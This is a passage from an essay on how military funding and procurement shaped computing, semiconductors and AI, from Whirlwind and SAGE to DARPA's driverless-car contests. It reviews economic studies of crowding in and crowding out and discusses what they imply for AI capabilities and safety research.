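The military's largest documented share of funding was in computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, and the government funded at least 19 computer projects between 1945 and 1955. Mowery cites the economist Kenneth Flamm's estimate that federal funds paid for 59 percent of computer research at seven leading companies, including IBM and General Electric, from 1949 to 1959.

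Whirlwind, a computer built at MIT, began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces its budget. The project's leader, Jay Forrester, planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but raised the estimate to $1.9 million in 1946 and almost $3 million in 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the mathematics budget of the Office of Naval Research, which then planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force kept the project going with its own funding because it needed a fast computer for air defence. The Navy eventually spent about $3.6 million and the Air Force $13.8 million, together roughly 20 times the original budget.

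The storage tubes of the time were expensive and unreliable, so Forrester's group developed magnetic-core memory, a grid of tiny rings that each store a 0 or a 1 according to the direction of their magnetisation. Within five years of its introduction in Whirlwind, core memory had replaced every other type, and it remained dominant until 1973. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from non-government sales, more than the armed forces had spent on Whirlwind.

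The air-defence system, called SAGE, used computers to combine radar reports from over 100 sources and display approaching aircraft on screens, so that officers could direct interceptors. Each centre had two computers, one of them on standby in case the other failed. The Air Force spent an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion on the system and finished it in 1963. By then the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE was not designed to stop, so it was a disappointment as air defence. The project did, however, greatly benefit the computer industry.

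IBM benefited most from SAGE. According to IBM's company history, the project brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. The National Research Council puts IBM's earnings from the 56 SAGE computers at over $500 million. IBM's history gives a price of $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion in all, so the total is uncertain but large by either estimate. IBM applied what it had learned from SAGE to Sabre, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964.

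People who left military computer projects took their knowledge with them. The organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. It treated this as part of its job and did not match higher salary offers. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and said the company rested entirely on Whirlwind's technology. The Army and Navy also let designs circulate. Army lawyers ruled that the basic ideas of the stored-program computer could not be patented because a report on them had already spread so widely. According to Mowery, the American services wanted a broad industry to draw on, unlike the British and Soviet militaries.

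Civilians would have had computers without SAGE. The British catering company J. Lyons ran a business program on its own computer in 1951. IBM already had much of the skill and customer base it needed from decades of selling punched-card machines. Core memory had several inventors, as Dr. Dobb's notes. But IBM might have moved more slowly without military demand. When it was deciding whether to produce its 650 computer, it forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government, and the expected government order influenced its decision. IBM eventually sold 1,800. Military orders made the most difference here because IBM had badly underestimated civilian demand.

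Telephone networks offer a loose civilian comparison. The National Research Council observes that the Cold War had little influence on telecommunications research, which AT&T mostly carried out for civilian purposes. Long-distance transmission stayed analogue through the 1950s, and AT&T installed its first commercial digital system only in 1962, four years after the first SAGE centre began sending digital data over phone lines. AT&T's monopoly may explain part of that gap, because it gave the company less reason to hurry.

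### The transistor and the integrated circuit

The transistor is the clearest case of a major invention without a military sponsor. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed it in 1947 to replace switches and amplifiers in the telephone network. In *Anteing Up*, a history of government and microelectronics, Slomovic (1988) reports no evidence that military demand contributed significantly to the invention.

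But the armed forces were close behind. The Army's Signal Corps was paying for the germanium research at Purdue. In June 1948, after a private demonstration for senior officers, the Bell physicist William Shockley asked a Signal Corps scientist, Harold Zahl, whether Purdue had already found the effect and the military had classified it. Zahl said no, but thought Purdue was about six months away. Bell's managers were also worried about secrecy, and had arranged the demonstration partly to find out whether the military would restrict the invention, which it did not. By 1953 the Pentagon was paying for pilot production lines at five companies, and it helped to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell symposium on the technology.

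Military money had a different role in the development of the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. The armed forces badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. A 1952 study had found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were better, but a large system contained thousands of them, and the connections between them often failed. If a guidance computer has 5,000 connections and each has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving a flight, the chance that they all survive is only 61 percent. With 500 connections, it is 95 percent. The demand for reliability therefore led towards circuits with more and more components on one chip, and these circuits later gave computers most of their capability.

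Military research programmes did not produce the integrated circuit. The Navy spent about $5 million on a project called Tinkertoy, the Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", and the Air Force pursued molecular electronics. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 with his employer's money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version suited to mass production. But Texas Instruments knew how much the military would pay. Mowery compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize, which rewards whoever solves a problem, whatever method they use.

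Most private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use integrated circuits in the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. John Tilton's estimates of the early market, which Slomovic reprints, show how fast other customers followed.

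| Year | All US shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Bought by government ($ million) | Government share | Bought by others ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

These figures include NASA and other civilian agencies, so they overstate the military share. In another series that Mowery uses, the government's share was 55 percent in 1965, but it fell just as steeply, to 10 percent by 1978. In Tilton's series, government purchases grew every year, but their share fell because private purchases grew faster.

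Early orders helped lower production costs by giving manufacturers experience. Tilton found that costs dropped by 20 to 30 percent each time the industry doubled its cumulative output. As a hypothetical example, a chip costs $100 to make once a firm has made 1,000 of them, and civilians will pay $30. If each doubling cuts the cost by 25 percent, the firm needs a little over four doublings, or about 18,000 chips in total, to reach the civilian price. A maker of office machines will wait for that price, so the firm needs an earlier buyer, such as an air force that needs a missile guidance computer and will pay more.

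The military also required a second supplier for each chip, so that trouble at one factory would not stop a weapons programme. Firms had to share designs and production methods to comply, which spread the knowledge. In 1959, new companies received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but accounted for 63 percent of semiconductor sales.

Military demand was weaker in Britain. G.W.A. Dummer of the Royal Radar Establishment, a military laboratory, described an integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. But British missile and space programmes shrank in the late 1950s, and European governments directed more of their money to research laboratories and established suppliers. American firms got ahead partly because of these differences in military purchasing, but also because the courts and antitrust officials had pushed AT&T to license its transistor patents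 cheaply.

### Artificial intelligence before deep learning

The military funded AI decades before there was a market for it. The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its computing office opened in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to extend human thinking. By 1965 the office's $15 million budget was far larger than that of the Navy's research office, according to the National Research Council. The computing office became the main funder of the leading American AI laboratories.

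This funding came from the military but reflected very little military demand. Jack Ruina, the agency's director, valued scientific merit above immediate usefulness to the armed forces, and Licklider worked largely without direction from him. That changed in the 1970s, after Congress had demanded a closer link between defence research and military missions. When results fell short of expectations, DARPA cut its spending on AI, a field that depended on the agency and had few other sources of funding.

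The Strategic Computing Initiative was a far more deliberate attempt to speed up AI. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its story in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative between 1983 and 1993, aiming to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together. It planned three applications to drive the research: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The initiative produced useful technology, especially in parallel computing, but not the machine intelligence that DARPA had set out to build.

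The failure came partly from DARPA ordering applications that needed methods nobody had yet invented. When the Air Force ordered chips for Minuteman II, it could choose a circuit that already worked and pay for better versions. Many AI programs of the 1980s relied on rules that experts had written by hand, and coped badly with situations the rules did not cover. The driverless vehicle followed a road in 1985, but only at walking pace. There were some practical successes. A planning program with roots in DARPA's AI research helped schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials said it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

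DARPA tried prizes next. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross a desert course of about 140 miles. The best vehicle travelled a little over 7 miles. The following year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through a mock city with other traffic. DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three contests. It also spent money on running them and supporting some teams, and universities and companies added their own.

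Congress had set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, but the Army missed it. Google, a civilian company, benefited most. It hired several leading contestants for the driverless-car project it began in 2009, which became Waymo.

Work on driverless cars also began separately in Europe. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, who taught at a German armed forces university, got a van to drive itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway. Carmakers and European governments then spent heavily on a civilian research programme, and in 1995 one of Dickmanns's cars drove from Munich to Denmark mostly by itself. This suggests that the contests accelerated the field and concentrated its talent in the United States, but the field could have advanced without them.

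Today's AI owes even less to Strategic Computing. Many small groups, some with military grants, developed the central method of today's AI, which is training large neural networks on data. The 2012 breakthrough came from a university laboratory in Toronto that used graphics chips made for video games. However, judging early funding by its first decades can also mislead. Ruttan admits that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have seen little commercial potential in the AI research DARPA was supporting.

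### Where military demand achieved less

By the late 1970s, the chips in American weapons were falling behind commercial ones. Military buyers had become a small part of the market, and they wanted parts that withstood extreme heat and radiation and stayed in production for the lifetime of a weapon. Chipmakers preferred larger customers with simpler requirements. The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. According to Mowery, the Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten, and the programme still failed to meet its objectives.

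Slomovic, writing while the programme was under way, found that the contractors had met the performance goals of the first phase. But by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips, mainly because the managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk untried and expensive parts. This fits the model in which trust limits the military's use of a technology more than capability does.

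Secrecy reduced the civilian benefit of VHSIC. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted commercial use of both the chips and the methods used to make them. The contractors had put about $300 million of their own money and some of their best designers into the work, presumably in the hope of commercial sales. Intel did not take part, and soon had a commercial processor with over a million transistors. Its success shows that the military no longer controlled the leading edge of chip technology, though it does not show that VHSIC slowed down its participants.

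*Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic and colleagues, drew on such cases to recommend changes in procurement that would let the armed forces adopt commercial advances faster. Innovation by then often moved from civilian industry to the military, the reverse of what military planners had long assumed. The Department of War's 2026 agreements with AI companies follow the book's approach. A military that buys a system already sold to millions of people has less influence over its development than the Air Force had over the first integrated circuits, so the military's share of AI spending matters as well as the amount.

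Soviet computing shows that a large military share is not enough either. Soviet engineers built their first electronic computer in Kyiv around 1950 and later built impressive machines for missile defence. But secrecy kept many designs away from civilian users, and there were no competing private firms to develop them for offices and factories. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main civilian computers on IBM's System/360. American military demand had been effective partly because commercial firms could sell the results to other customers.

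### Was war necessary?

Ruttan bases his argument for military demand on the weakness of the alternatives. A radically new technology can take decades to become profitable, and much of the benefit goes to people other than its inventor, so private firms invest too little and too late. Governments could pay for civilian technology directly, but Ruttan finds that Congress has rarely sustained such programmes outside agriculture and health. The threat of war has overcome this reluctance. In the summary of his book, he concludes that military procurement is unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war.

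Two of Ruttan's own examples weaken the claim that military demand is necessary. Private companies developed electric power before the military had any serious role in it. Biotechnology grew from more than three decades of research paid for mostly by foundations and civilian agencies, and when defence laboratories became interested in biological weapons, they had to turn to universities for expertise. AI has since become a partial third exception. Ruttan doubted that private firms could supply major new technologies without substantial public support, but companies have paid for most of AI's growth since 2012, building on earlier public research.

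At least one of his figures also looks too high. He writes that defence-related purchases made up almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960. In the official figures that Slomovic reprints, the government's share that year was 48 percent, its peak. He may have counted chips that private firms bought to build military equipment.

A common reply to Ruttan is that military demand affected when these technologies arrived more than whether they did. This is compatible with his own claim, in the summary of his lecture, that the six industries would have been "substantially delayed". The near misses suggest fairly short delays: about six months between Bell and Purdue, 11 months between the 707 and the DC-8, and two years for the engines of large airliners. But these are gaps between competitors in a world that already had a large military budget. Douglas used a military engine, and the Army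 was paying Purdue. Without that budget, the delays would probably have been longer, and we can't tell from these gaps how much longer.

For AI, timing could matter a great deal, because powerful systems that arrive earlier leave less time for safety research. The reply therefore weakens the claim that war was necessary, but not the claim that military demand speeds up capabilities.

Military demand can also affect which version of a technology becomes standard. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine. The government's first civilian power station followed directly from that decision. By 1962 the country had seven prototype power plants using different cooling methods, but within a few years two water-cooled designs had become the industry standard and experimentation had ended. Utilities did little nuclear research of their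 own and largely accepted a type of reactor that the Navy had chosen to power a submarine. Safety, health and environmental concerns helped to stop the industry's expansion at the end of the 1970s. Whether another type of reactor would have been safer or cheaper is still disputed.

### The missing failures

These cases became famous because they succeeded, which distorts the evidence. Few people remember Tinkertoy or the Army's micromodules. The United States also spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew. Researchers who start with successful industries and look for military money in their past will find plenty of it, but they won't learn how often such money failed to produce results.

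Military funding was also so common that finding it in a technology's history proves little. Around 1960 the Pentagon paid for roughly half of all American research and development. If military support made no difference to success and half of all technologies had it, the chance that six successful technologies picked at random all had it would be about 2 percent. If the share was 80 percent, as it may have been in some branches of electronics, the chance would be 26 percent. Ruttan also did not pick his cases at random. He was looking for industries in which the military had played an important part, so it would not be surprising to find military support in every case.

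The larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison group, since nobody can observe the United States of the 1950s without a Cold War. Britain and the Soviet Union differed from the United States in their wealth, laws and companies as well as in what their armed forces bought. Douglas and Boeing are also a poor comparison because they shared most of the same military benefits. Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences, and Gross and Sampat did this to study whether wartime research money had lasting effects on the places that received it.

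## Statistical studies of defence spending and innovation

Economists have measured the effects of military spending by comparing many industries, firms or places, which gives them a comparison group that histories of single technologies lack. Their main difficulty is that governments often choose to fund fields that are already promising.

Suppose a defence ministry considers ten fields of research and adds $10 million to each of the five where scientists expect a breakthrough. Companies were already planning to raise their spending from $100 million to $140 million in each of those five fields, and to $110 million in each of the others. Even if the public money changes nothing, companies will spend $30 million more in a funded field than in an unfunded one, and an economist who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that each public dollar attracts three private dollars.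 The opposite error is also possible, because a government that rescues failing industries will seem to be driving out private research. Economists call this the identification problem, and they try to get around it by looking for changes in military spending that were unrelated to a technology's prospects.

### Research money and private research

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used changes in defence research budgets that followed wars, terrorist attacks and elections. They studied 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009, along with more than 12,000 French firms. When a country raises its defence research budget after an attack, it is unlikely to be responding to the state of its chemical industry. Some industries always receive much more of that budget than others. If the budget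 grows by $1 billion, and aerospace usually gets 40 percent of it and textiles 1 percent, the method predicts an extra $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. They used these predictions to isolate the part of government funding that officials had not tailored to an industry's prospects. They then checked whether an industry's private research grew faster where that part had grown, compared with the same industry in other countries.

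Moretti and colleagues found crowding in, with a 10 percent rise in government-funded research leading to 5 to 6 percent more private research in the same industry. An earlier version of their paper, released in November 2019, put the figure at 4.3 percent, which ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, repeated. In that version, they divided each country's defence budget among industries mostly by American proportions. In an August 2020 revision, they used a mix of American and French proportions, weighted by how closely each country's patents resembled American and French ones, and allowed for each country's long-run trend in research. Their main estimate rose to 5.2 percent, which is within the published range.

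The 0.52 in the paper is an elasticity, which compares percentage changes, but it is easy to misread as a dollar amount. ITIF made this mistake in the headline of its *Fact of the Week* (2021), which said that each dollar of defence research leads to 52 cents of private research. Converting the elasticity into dollars requires multiplying it by the ratio of private to public research spending.

| Setting | Elasticity | Private spending per unit of public spending | Extra private research per extra unit of public money |
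|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | 0.52 | 1.2 | $0.64 |
| Average across the OECD data | 0.52 | about 12 | $6 |
| French firms | 0.12 | about 7 | €0.85 |
| A field like commercial AI (invented) | 0.52 | 100 | $52 |

ITIF's figure of 52 cents would be right only for an industry with equal public and private spending. The last row shows why applying the elasticity mechanically to AI would be a mistake. Companies pay for most AI research, so a small military contribution can be a large percentage increase in public money, but it is hard to believe that a dollar from the Pentagon would cause companies to add $52. The true elasticity is probably much lower where the public share is tiny.

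The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error in the 2020 revision that runs from about 1 to 9 percent more private research for each 10 percent increase in public research money. An attack or a war might also lead firms to expect more weapons orders and do more research even without public research money. Moretti and colleagues tested this by checking whether military wages or purchases other than research predicted private research, and neither did. They acknowledge, however, that the economist Mirko Draca found more patents and research at American firms that won more procurement contracts.

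When one government funded more research in an industry, private firms in the same industry abroad usually did more research too, especially in countries with similar technology. If the same is true of AI, American military money will also speed up some foreign AI companies. But the sample included only OECD members, so it leaves out China, and most of its foreign firms were in countries friendly to the United States.

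### Contracts and the prospect of sales

In the 1980s the economist Frank Lichtenberg questioned whether research contracts drew in private money. Earlier researchers had noticed that firms with more federal research contracts also spent more of their own money on research. Lichtenberg found that this link largely disappeared once he accounted for the firms' sales to the government. He argued that firms do research to win orders. In 1988 he estimated that each extra dollar of competitive procurement led firms to spend about 54 cents more on research, while contracts awarded without competition tended to reduce private research.

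Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca found in 2021 that research contracts drew in private money because the winner could expect later orders without competition. This seems at first to contradict the finding above, but the two are compatible if timing matters. A firm will invest to secure a future monopoly, but it has less reason to invest once it has the order.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares small businesses that narrowly won research funding from the US Air Force with those that narrowly missed it. The Air Force awards the money through competitions. Three evaluators score each proposal, and the highest-scoring proposals are funded until the money runs out. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like firms just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. This makes the comparison more reliable than those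 in most other studies.

From 2018 the Air Force's research grant programme for firms ran two types of competition side by side. Conventional competitions set narrow topics, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the open competition, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell and colleagues followed 2,283 firms that had never won an award from the programme before. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11 percentage points, of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 9 points. Winning a conventional award raised none of these, though it was worth about $150,000 compared with $50,000 for an open one. Conventional awards did raise a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same programme, which suggests that some firms had come to rely on small research grants.

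Open topics attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain why the open topics succeeded. But winning an open award also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and among conventional topics, the less specific ones led to more patents. The measures have weaknesses. The study counts a later military contract as adoption of the firm's technology, although the contract may be for something else, and investors may value the Air Force's approval more than the research. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, also worked for the Air Force.

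For AI, this result implies that defence funding will favour capabilities over safety unless an agency deliberately acts to prevent it. Firms allowed to propose anything will mostly offer what they are already building for commercial customers, so an agency that wants safety research usually has to ask for it. A request for a tool to verify one particular weapon would resemble the narrow topics that achieved so little. A broad call for ways to make AI systems more trustworthy might do better, but nobody has tested that in the Air Force data.

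### Places that received wartime and space money

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, looked for effects that lasted decades. They collected all 2,254 research contracts of OSRD, the wartime agency that funded the American radar programme, and identified 3,137 patented inventions that came from its work. They then divided the United States into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its 1941–1948 patents that OSRD had funded.

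Before 1940, clusters were growing at the same rate regardless of how much money they would later receive from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Patenting in the better-funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back afterwards, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD support were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none. Neither the contractors' own patents nor later government research money accounted for the growth. New firms and firms from elsewhere had moved in, apparently to be near skilled people and one another.

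The selection of clusters could still cause error. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD did not deliberately pick future growth industries, because it chose projects to win the war and gave little thought to peacetime sales. But it did pick researchers who could deliver quickly, many of whom worked in places that were already strong. According to *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the growth seemed to concentrate in counties that already held more patents in the relevant technologies.

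A second limit is that one county's gain may be another's loss. An engineer who moves from Ohio to Massachusetts widens the gap between the two states by two engineers without adding any to the country. To check for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50 percent more than patenting in the other two countries. Relocation within the United States is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but part of the difference may reflect conditions in France, which had spent four years under occupation, and Britain, which was nearly bankrupt in 1945.

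The most relevant finding for AI is that American invention shifted permanently towards electronics and communications, the fields OSRD had emphasised. A large enough burst of military money can therefore influence what a country's researchers work on long after the money stops. Gross and Sampat are again cautious about generalising, because the research system is now bigger and global. At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, but it now pays for a far smaller fraction of commercial AI research.

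Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race in *Moonshot* (2025). NASA is a civilian agency, but rivalry with the Soviet Union drove its budget. To avoid the identification problem, they used declassified intelligence assessments of Soviet space technology to find American places whose earlier patents resembled that technology, and which therefore stood to gain when the US government tried to catch up. They found that manufacturing output and employment grew in space-related industries where NASA's contractors did their research, but that the gains were about as large as those from other types of government spending.

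### Productivity across the whole economy

More patents or research spending do not necessarily make an economy more productive. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tested the effect of government research spending with American data from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every major change in research budgets at five agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, and kept those that did not seem to be responses to the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, for 15 years after each change.

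They found that non-defence research had large benefits after a long delay. An increase that raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. They estimated the return at 140 to 210 percent, so each extra dollar in that stock adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year. After an increase in defence research, productivity in their main analysis rose for some years and then fell, but the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. They could not calculate a reliable return for defence research.

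Fieldhouse and Mertens say that the benefits of defence research may take longer than 15 years to appear, so this finding doesn't show that there are none. They also suggest two reasons why the benefits of defence and non-defence research might really differ. Secrecy slows the spread of military technology, and defence money goes mainly to development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence research spending went to development, while an extra dollar of non-defence research spending raised spending on basic research by up to 32 cents. Basic research tends to be useful to more people.

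In *May 2025 Updates*, Clancy (2025) compares these returns with an estimate by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that all research, public and private, returns 67 percent on average. Private research made up about 54 percent of American research spending after the war and defence research about 26 percent, which leaves roughly 20 percent for non-defence government research. If that 20 percent returned 175 percent, the middle of the range, the other 80 percent would need to return only 40 percent to produce the average. The two estimates are compatible only if private and defence research together return much less than non-defence government research.

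Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico (2025) found that increases in American military spending raised output and productivity in the long run. They attribute this to the part of the extra money that went to research. Their result suggests that a military expansion as a whole can affect output and productivity even when economists cannot detect a separate effect from the defence research budget.

### Evidence of crowding out

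All the results so far depend on people being available to do the extra research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research money pays salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly, so part of any increase in government spending only raises pay. He found this effect in American wage survey data, especially in occupations close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that standard estimates of the effect of public research money could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Firms without government contracts also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

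Goolsbee's result is a problem for studies that measure success in dollars, because a company that gives its engineers a 10 percent raise spends more on research without doing more of it. The 2019 version of the paper by Moretti and colleagues reported that the extra private spending reflected more research jobs and not just higher labour costs. In the 2020 revision, they described most of their estimates for jobs and wages as too imprecise for firm conclusions, and the published abstract does not include the 2019 claim. Simple correlations in the French data still show research jobs growing much more than research pay, which suggests that French firms could find people to hire.

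Military demand can also hold back private innovation through secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Inventors could not disclose these inventions or apply for patents abroad until the government lifted the orders, which it did for nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross found that the affected firms moved their patenting to other technologies, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. He also found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but delayed commercial use and discouraged later inventions that would have built on the secret ones. A secrecy order on a method for controlling AI systems could have the same effects, including discouraging safety researchers from building on it.

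The economic historian Alexander Field makes the broadest case for crowding out. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he argues against the common belief that war production taught American industry to be efficient. He calculates that manufacturing productivity was lower in 1948 than in 1941. Factories had to switch abruptly to unfamiliar products and cope with shortages of materials, which some managers hoarded. Much of what workers learned about building bombers and tanks became useless when the orders stopped in 1945.

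### Purchases: aircraft and face recognition

Ethan Ilzetzki studied some of the same factories in *Learning by Necessity* (2024) and reached a more optimistic conclusion. He used wartime records of individual aircraft production lines. Efficient plants might have attracted more orders, so he relied on changes in military strategy, which altered the types of aircraft the armed forces wanted for reasons unrelated to any one plant. Productivity rose where orders increased, mostly at plants already close to capacity. Managers there could not simply add workers and machines, so they had to improve production methods, subcontract more work and reduce absenteeism.

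Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. A plant can learn to build a bomber in fewer hours while productivity falls across manufacturing, because other plants are short of aluminium or have just started making a new product. Skill at building one type of bomber also counts as a gain in Ilzetzki's data, even if no civilian benefits from it. His evidence is about production efficiency, so it does not show whether large orders lead to better aircraft designs.

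The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, in which Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese companies that make face-recognition software. The software learns from examples, and a police force with thousands of street cameras has far more examples than most companies can collect. A company that wins a police contract may gain access to video from these cameras, and can reuse the trained software, or parts of it, in products for shops and banks.

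Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had all won police contracts. Some worked for forces with many cameras, which gave them access to more data, and others for forces with few. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police presumably hire the better companies. The researchers counted each company's new software products before and after its first contract, and separated commercial products from those for the government. Companies with access to more data later released substantially more commercial software. This indicates that the data made a difference beyond the money and prestige that come with any contract.

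In a related paper, *AI-tocracy* (2023), they and Andrew Kao found that local unrest led police forces to order more face recognition, and that the companies that received the orders then produced more software for both government and commercial customers. Unrest in a Chinese city has little to do with the prospects of a software company, so it can help with the identification problem, as wars did for Moretti and colleagues.

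Armies differ from police forces, but drone video and radar recordings could have a similar effect for military suppliers, depending on the terms of access. An American company that trains a model on classified video usually cannot sell that model to civilian customers. Extra data also help less with general-purpose language models, for which companies already have plenty, than with narrow tasks such as recognising vehicles from above. Unlike an engineer, the same video can be used by many companies at once, so crowding out is much less of a concern when the military contributes data than when it hires people.

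### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted and how long they waited.

| Study | Period of the data | What it counted | Time after the money arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | 1987–2009 | Private research spending | One year |
| Howell and colleagues | 2017–2023 | Contracts, venture capital, patents | Three years or more |
| Gross and Sampat | 1930–1970 | Patents | Up to 25 years after the war |
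| Fieldhouse and Mertens | 1948–2021 | Business productivity | Up to 15 years |
| Goolsbee | Late 1960s to early 1990s | Scientists' pay | Immediate |
| Ilzetzki | Second World War | Productivity of aircraft plants | During the war |
| Beraja and colleagues | 2010s | New software products | A few years |

The first and fourth studies conflict most sharply, and timing probably explains part of the difference. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rose after an increase in defence research, but the rise later reversed. A researcher would therefore see crowding in after one year but little of it left after 15. The two studies also measure different outcomes. An aerospace company that spends more of its own money on a better missile adds to private research, but may not raise productivity in the rest of the economy.

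Slow returns alone cannot explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting benefit from defence research. Gross and Sampat found that a cluster with twice the OSRD share produced about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, so most of the effect appeared within 15 years of the war. OSRD may have been unusual. It worked on young technologies such as microwave electronics, and the government released many of its secrets in 1945. A much larger share of Cold War budgets went to routine weapons development, and the government did not release the secret results.

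Spare capacity also varied. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so the first war orders could put idle people and factories to work. By 1944 there was almost nobody left to hire, and further orders drew workers away from other jobs. Scientists became scarce much sooner than factory workers. Averaging across periods is therefore risky, because a defence contract that creates new research during a recession may mostly move researchers from one employer to another during a boom.

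### When engineers and chips are scarce

AI in 2026 resembles a boom, since companies already compete fiercely for experienced researchers and advanced chips. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 specialists, each paid $1 million a year, and that companies have a fixed hiring budget of $1 billion. An army then enters the market with another $200 million to hire from the same group.

| How supply responds (invented) | Annual pay | Specialists in total | Working for the army | Working for companies |
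|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply at existing pay | $1 million | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Supply rises in proportion to pay | $1.1 million | 1,095 | 183 | 913 |
| Fixed supply | $1.2 million | 1,000 | 167 | 833 |

In the last case, spending on research rises by 20 percent but the amount of research does not change. The army still gets what it wants, because 167 people now work on its problems. Military demand can therefore redirect a field even when it can't enlarge it. Its effect on safety depends on which people move. If the army hires 167 engineers who were improving chatbots and has them test weapons, safety work grows. If companies respond to higher salaries by closing the teams that earn them the least money, safety work could shrink without the army intending it.

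The supply of researchers should respond more over a longer period, as students choose their subjects and universities expand. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after an increase in non-defence research funding, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1 percent, peaking after about ten years. Increases in defence research funding did not affect such measures as consistently. A military that relies on its own research budget may therefore keep drawing on a workforce that other agencies pay to train.

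Chips follow a similar pattern, because a new factory takes years to build. But Ilzetzki's study of aircraft plants suggests that producers at the limit of their capacity sometimes find better methods. AI companies that cannot get enough chips have a reason to design models that need fewer. This would advance capabilities, but it would not help safety unless the companies used the computing power they saved for testing.

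Commercial spending also makes some military money less important. Early government orders for integrated circuits paid for capacity that did not yet exist, but commercial customers are already paying for AI chips and models on a far larger scale. The evidence on crowding in should therefore apply to AI best where there are few civilian buyers, as Acemoglu's theory also predicts. Most types of safety research have few paying customers, so military money could in principle expand them substantially.

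### Safety is missing from the data

None of these studies measured safety. Ilzetzki's productivity figures don't show how often the aircraft crashed. The Chinese data count a face-recognition product as one new product even if it leads police to the wrong person. Patent counts give a patent on a missile the same weight as a patent on the lock that prevents its accidental launch.

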